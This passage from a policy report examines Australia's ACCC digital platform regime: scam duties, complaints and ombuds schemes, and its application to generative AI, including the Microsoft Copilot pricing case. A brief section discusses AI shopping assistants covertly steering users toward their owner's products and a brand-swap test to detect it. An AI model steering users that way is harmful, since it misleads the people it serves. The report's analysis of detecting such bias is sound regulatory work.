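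Allens' *Consumer law reform* explains how the duties would work. Suppose a social media user sees an advertisement in which a celebrity appears to recommend a fake investment. Under the "notice and action" duty, the platform would have to give the user an easy way to report it. The platform would have to promptly remove the advertisement or explain why it was staying up, and tell the user and others who might be affected. It would also have to warn other platforms and the relevant agencies. If it failed in these duties and users were harmed, it would have to provide redress.

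The ACCC also wanted to stop some of these advertisements from appearing. Platforms would have to check the identity documents and business details of advertisers, app developers and merchants, and confirm that anyone advertising financial products had the appropriate licence from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. These checks would make it harder for scammers to open new accounts as fast as platforms closed the old ones, though a criminal with a convincing stolen identity could still pass them.

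The ACCC wanted platforms to explain what they do to check that reviews are genuine, or to say so if they do nothing. It also wanted them to publish reports on scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, and on their efforts against them. The regulator could specify what these reports must contain, because the ACCC found that the platforms' voluntary reports gave too little information to judge their performance.

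### What the scam figures can show

To support its case, the ACCC cited reports to Scamwatch, its scam-reporting service, which showed that losses from scams on social networks and mobile apps rose from A$49 million in 2020 to A$92 million in 2021. The ACCC estimated that only 13 per cent of victims report to Scamwatch, and concluded that the true losses were probably much higher.

Dividing the A$92 million in reported losses by 0.13 would give the true total, about A$708 million, only if people who report lose the same amount on average as people who don't. Someone who loses A$5,000 probably has more reason to report it than someone who loses A$200. If 13 of 100 victims lose A$5,000 each and report it, while the other 87 lose A$200 each and don't, the reported losses are A$65,000 and the true total is A$82,400, but dividing by 0.13 gives A$500,000. The estimate could instead be too low if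 shame keeps the people with the largest losses from reporting. The 13 per cent figure is also an estimate for scam victims in general, and reporting may differ for scams on platforms.

So true losses were higher than A$92 million, but these figures cannot show by how much. More people reporting losses might also explain some of the increase between the two years.

### What the scams law covers and leaves out

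The government acted on scams first. Its *Government Response to ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2023) cited A$86.5 million for anti-scam measures, including a National Anti-Scam Centre that opened in July 2023. Parliament then passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025, which requires regulated companies to prevent, detect, report and respond to scams.

The Act applies to sectors that the government designates. In May 2026 the government designated banking, telecommunications and digital platforms in the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026*, with partial exceptions for all three during a transitional period. In one way this goes further than the ACCC's recommendation, which covered only platforms. A scam may begin with a text message and end with a bank transfer, so it makes sense to give telecoms companies and banks duties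 as well.

The ACCC wanted scam duties for at least six types of platform service: search, social media, private messaging, app stores, online marketplaces and digital advertising. The designation covers only instant messaging, internet search and social media. A scam by a fake seller on a marketplace could therefore fall outside the framework unless it also used a designated service.

The scams framework also largely excludes fake reviews and harmful apps. In 2023 the government promised to look for "appropriate and balanced solutions" to fake reviews, and suggested it might use dispute resolution or rules on misinformation. A business that posts fake reviews of itself can still break the ban on misleading conduct, but the platform has no specific duty to explain how it checks reviews. The US and Britain have gone further. The US Federal Trade Commission announced a rule in August 2024 against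 buying, selling and suppressing reviews, and Britain's 2024 Act also has new protections.

The government said it might include duties concerning harmful apps in a code for app stores under the new competition regime. That regime is still only a proposal, so any protection the code would give, for example to a child who downloads an unsuitable game, depends on a competition law being passed.

### Resolving disputes with platforms

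Good rules are of limited use to people who cannot get an answer from a platform. According to Allens' summary of the ACCC's findings, platforms often reserve the right to close an account for any reason and do not adequately explain why. Many disputes involve too little money to justify going to court.

The ACCC recommended minimum standards for platforms' own complaints processes. Users would find the process through a link on the website or app. They would receive a prompt acknowledgement with a timetable, then a reply explaining how the platform had applied its rules and how far it had relied on automated decisions. Users whose complaints were handled automatically could ask to deal with a human. Platforms would record or publish how many complaints they received, how long these took and what the outcomes were.

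If the user was still unhappy, an independent ombuds scheme could take over. It could demand information, make decisions binding on the platform and order compensation. It could also refer problems affecting many users for further action. Platforms that refused to take part or ignored a decision would face penalties. Australia already has similar schemes, such as the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which telecoms companies fund and which can order up to A$100,000 in compensation.

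Platforms replied that they handle too many complaints to give up automation. The ACCC agreed that automated decisions should continue, provided people could reach a human when they needed one. It left open whether the ombuds should cover every platform or only some. Small platforms might struggle with the cost, but excluding them would leave their users without help.

In the 2024 survey, 82 per cent of respondents supported an independent body for disputes that users could not resolve with a platform. When asked about particular services, 91 per cent thought such a body was important for online marketplaces. These answers are little guide to how many people would use the scheme or whether it would be worth its cost.

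The government accepted in 2023 that platforms' complaints processes were inadequate, but asked the industry to write voluntary standards by July 2024 rather than imposing them. Eight months after that deadline, the ACCC's final report called for further progress on minimum standards and an external body to resolve disputes.

Parliament's online safety law of November 2026, the Digital Duty of Care, may partly address unresolved disputes. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* describes a model that required services to have an internal dispute resolution process. This is close to the first half of what the ACCC wanted, but an online safety law is better suited to a user whose abuse report was ignored than to a shop owner disputing advertising fees. An internal process also leaves the platform to judge complaints against itself.

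Scam victims are due to get their own external dispute scheme. When the scams law passed, AFCA, the financial ombudsman, said in *Australian Financial Complaints Authority welcomes passing of scams prevention legislation* that people should keep taking complaints about platforms to the companies themselves until that scheme was ready. By early December 2026, no law had created a general ombuds for platforms, so a seller whose marketplace account disappears without explanation must still persuade the platform to reconsider or pay to go to court.

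## How the ACCC applied the scheme to generative AI

The ACCC published its 2022 report less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it designed the scheme before chatbots were a mass product. The scheme can still cover new services, because the regulator could write another code and designate more companies without changing the principles in the Act. Over the next two and a half years, the ACCC used the report's categories of harm to study generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, but it did not ask for an AI code.

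### From search to the whole AI supply chain

The seventh interim report, published in November 2023, looked at how Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft add products around their main services. Its examples were smart home devices and online storage, but the same pattern matters for AI because a company that already supplies someone's phone, email and files can add an assistant to all of them as soon as it has one.

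The ninth report, published in December 2024, re-examined search engines. They had begun using AI to summarise results, hold conversations and help with ranking, and new companies were offering their own AI search. The ACCC thought this might help smaller companies challenge Google, but found little effect so far. Google and Microsoft already had established search engines and were active at several stages of AI production, so they were well placed to benefit from the change.

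The ACCC's *March 2025 final report* (2025) covers generative AI as a whole last, alongside cloud computing and online gaming. The ACCC considered four layers of the industry. Chip makers such as Nvidia supply the processors, and cloud companies rent out computing power. Developers use both to build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, and other companies build applications on them. Several big platforms work at more than one layer, so they may compete against companies that depend on them, as app store owners do.

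Much of the 2022 report's list of conduct also applies to AI, but the evidence in the final report varied widely between types of conduct.

| Conduct | How it could happen in AI | Evidence by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preferencing | A marketplace's shopping assistant recommends the marketplace's own goods when a rival's would suit the shopper better | Hypothetical |
| Tying | A phone maker builds its own assistant into the operating system, so buyers must take both | Platforms were adding AI to existing products, but the ACCC thought it too early to judge the effect |
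| Obstacles to interoperability | A cloud company makes rivals' AI tools work badly on its service | Complaints overseas, and no specific Australian case in submissions |
| Obstacles to switching | A developer must rework its software to move to different chips or another cloud | Overseas regulators had described the costs |
| Exclusive agreements | A model developer agrees to use only one cloud company | Overseas regulators had heard concerns about such contracts |
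| Data-related barriers | A platform improves its AI with data from users it already has | The ACCC thought established platforms may have this advantage |

### How strong the evidence was

The shopping assistant is similar to the app store that ranks its own apps first, but it could do more harm. If it names only one product, the shopper can't skip to the next result or compare the product with others, as they could in a list of search results.

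A company could also favour itself further up the chain, by supplying competing developers with a worse version of its foundation model. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, reasoned that this would be profitable if the company could earn more from taking over the applications market than from licensing the model. Suppose a company makes A$30 million a year in profit from licensing its model to rival makers of accounting software, and would make an extra A$50 million a year from its own accounting software if all the rivals' customers switched to it. If degrading the model cost the company all its licensing profit, it would have to gain more than 60 per cent of that extra profit to be better off.

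It would capture much less if the rivals could buy or download another model that was nearly as good. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open language models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, and they are still some months behind. An open model may still be good enough for accounting software. But an open model's licence can restrict how it is used. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited developers from using the model to improve any competing language model. American and Portuguese regulators have also warned that a developer can attract users with an open model and restrict access later.

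The most serious allegations in the final report concerned Nvidia, a chipmaker that most consumers never deal with directly. The ACCC cited press reports that American and European authorities were examining whether Nvidia tied its processors to its networking equipment, and whether it charged more or limited supply to customers who also bought from competitors.

On interoperability, the ACCC cited a letter from a group of American start-ups and technology companies led by the investor Y Combinator. The group complained that iPhone users had to wait for Apple's delayed AI version of Siri because other developers could not freely integrate their own assistants into the phone. The restriction was real, though these companies would benefit if Apple removed it. SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, raised only a hypothetical case, in which rival AI tools might not work with Amazon's cloud.

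No submission identified a specific undue restriction on AI interoperability or switching in Australia. Amazon pointed out that its Bedrock service lets developers choose and switch among models from several companies. This is some evidence that the market was working, but there may be other reasons why no submission identified a restriction. A small developer that depends on a cloud company may not want to criticise it in public, and many businesses had only just begun to use these products and had not yet tried to switch.

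Exclusive partnerships have also changed since then. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October. An ACCC code based on the original arrangement would have been out of date within a year.

### AI inside services people already use

The final report had firmer evidence about AI features that platforms had added to existing products. When Meta first added its assistant to Facebook and Instagram, a button in the search bar that had previously run an ordinary search opened the assistant instead. Meta could therefore send existing users to a new product without their looking for it, while a rival chatbot had to win each user separately. The ACCC saw a similar advantage for companies that supply messaging apps and office software.

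Such integration can also increase competition. The ACCC noted that building Microsoft's Copilot assistant into the Bing search engine and the Edge browser may help Microsoft challenge Google. A general ban on bundling AI would block this along with harmful bundling. The 2022 design handles this problem fairly well because a regulator could designate Google for search and leave Microsoft free to experiment with its smaller search engine.

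The scheme is less suited to some other complaints. In February 2025 the education company Chegg sued Google in the United States, claiming that AI summaries of search results, which drew on Chegg's material, had reduced its traffic and revenue. A code could treat this as unfair dealing with a business user. But the ACCC's earlier examples of unfair dealing involved contract terms and complaints procedures, and a website whose material appears in a summary may have no contract with the search engine.

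AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a flight and paying for it, raise further problems. The final report described advanced agents built into devices as an expected development that might replace visits to online marketplaces and so reduce their advertising revenue. By June 2026 the assistant minister responsible for competition, Andrew Leigh, was describing systems that search, recommend, price and buy on a user's behalf. MLex's *AI 'invisible agents' pose new competition risks, Australian minister says* (2026) lists the four risks in Leigh's speech: hidden steering, personalised pricing, gaming of agents, and tacit coordination between algorithms. Leigh also saw benefits, since agents could make searching easier and help small companies reach customers. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed the subject the following month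 in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026).

Hidden steering is close to self-preferencing, so a code could deal with it. Tacit coordination does not obviously fit anything on the 2022 list. The ACCC discussed an American case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords after they had shared private data about their leases. The landlords had signed contracts with RealPage, so prosecutors had an agreement to challenge. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, told the ACCC that existing competition law could deal with such cases. The ACCC was less sure, because two sellers' algorithms might each learn that high prices are profitable without any agreement between the sellers. Codes that cover only a few designated platforms would not help much, because the sellers could be ordinary shops.

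### The Microsoft 365 price rise

The clearest Australian example in the final report became a consumer law case. Microsoft added Copilot and an AI design tool to Microsoft 365, its subscription to programs such as Word and Excel. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan by 46 per cent, from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

Subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a Personal Classic plan, which left out the AI and still cost A$109. Microsoft did not mention this plan in its email about the new prices. According to customers and a Microsoft support worker, subscribers saw it only after they began to cancel.

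In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million Australians by telling them, in effect, to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to Classic. If all 2.7 million had paid the higher price for a year, they would have spent at least an extra A$108 million in total, although some presumably wanted Copilot.

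Britain's CMA followed in July 2026, opening an investigation into whether Microsoft had misled customers when it added Copilot and obscured the cheaper plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The investigation covered personal and family plans (The News International, 2026, *UK regulator probes Microsoft over copilot pricing*).

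The ACCC could use the old ban on misleading conduct because the cheaper plan still existed. If Microsoft had withdrawn it, the emails would have been accurate, and customers would have had to pay for Copilot or give up Word. The ACCC would then have needed a competition case or a code that banned tying. The code would need careful drafting, because a rule that only required Microsoft to sell Word without Copilot would have allowed it to hide that option on the cancellation page.

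### Whether the 2022 report became the template

There is a good case that the ACCC applied its 2022 scheme to generative AI. In its final report, the ACCC examined AI under headings it had used in 2022, and it cited the earlier report when discussing app rankings and interoperability. The scheme's structure would also suit gradual expansion. If AI assistants became as hard for businesses to avoid as app stores, the government could designate the companies that supply them and write another code.

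But the ACCC's fifth recommendation in 2025 was only that it should continue monitoring emerging technologies under the proposed competition regime, with the power to compel information. It did not list the AI chapter among those supporting its recommendations for competition reform, and the government's 2024 proposal prioritised app stores and advertising technology. So far, the ACCC has used the 2022 report as a checklist for studying AI, and the rules for AI have not yet been written.

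Caution made sense because the ACCC had little Australian evidence, but it also risks acting too late, which was the ACCC's own argument in 2022 against relying on the courts. Monitoring is uncertain too, because the ACCC's power to demand information from companies for its inquiry ended with the inquiry, and Parliament has not passed the law that would provide a replacement. The ACCC can still demand documents when it suspects a breach, but that is less useful for learning how a new market works before anyone has broken a rule.

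### Where the design fits AI badly

The number of users, one of the ACCC's criteria for designation, is a reasonable first test for a social network, but it can miss a company whose power comes from supplying other businesses. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 300,000 monthly users in Australia, but 40 software companies have built its model into products used by 9 million people. Counting only the chatbot's users makes the developer look small. The 40 customers would also fall far short of the EU's threshold for business users, even after scaling it for Australia's population. Adding up the users of the 40 products gives a better idea of the developer's reach, but it counts people more than once if they use several of the products.

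Some of these supply arrangements are very large. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. An Australian who asks Siri a question is Apple's user, though part of the answer may depend on Google. A regulator would learn more about Google's position from the contract than from the number of people who have downloaded the Gemini app. The ACCC's market power criterion could bring a supplier like this under the scheme, though more slowly.

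Even after designation, favouritism in a chatbot is harder to prove than in an ordinary ranking. A language model has no list of weighted ranking factors for the regulator to inspect. It may favour its owner's products because the owner instructed it to, or because its training data contained more praise for them. It may also give different answers to the same question.

The regulator would have to test the results instead. It could ask the assistant 1,000 shopping questions, each describing two similar products, and then repeat them with the brand names swapped. If the assistant chose its owner's brand in 700 cases both times, the name would be influencing the choice. The code would still have to specify whether the company is responsible for unintended bias. Requiring the company to test for such bias and correct it would avoid an argument about motive.

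### What Britain and the EU have done

Both regimes have reached AI through companies they had designated, or were designating, for something else. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for general search. The designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep this under review. Whether someone who asks Google's AI a question is using a regulated service therefore depends on which product they use.

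The EU has used Google's existing duties under the Digital Markets Act. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should give rivals access to the Android features that its own AI services use. The proceedings also covered the search data that Google must share, including whether chatbot providers are entitled to it. The Commission could do this without first designating an AI service because Google was already a gatekeeper for both Android and search.

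Australia cannot yet take this route, but a law based on the 2022 scheme would let it do something similar for AI inside search engines, app stores and phones, without first deciding whether AI needs its own code. The law would not cover independent model developers and chip makers, the companies the user tests fit worst.

### Australia's separate work on AI

The government has meanwhile dealt with AI mainly through general law. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* found that consumer law, combined with other laws, can still protect people who use AI. Ministers announced the result in October 2025, adding that the ACCC had the tools it needed to manage the risks from AI products and that a few minor changes would make the rules clearer (Australian Treasury, 2025). The Microsoft case supports this view on misleading conduct. However, the review was about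 consumer protection, so it is weak evidence on whether competition law can deal with a model supplier that favours its own applications.

In July 2026 the government published AI safety priorities that included consumer protection, the digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and automated decisions (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). In November it was consulting on updating Australian law for AI. Tamil Murasu (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper in Singapore, described the aims as improving competition law and protecting consumers as the use of AI grows. Changes to the general law could cover pricing algorithms used by ordinary sellers, which codes for designated platforms would not cover.
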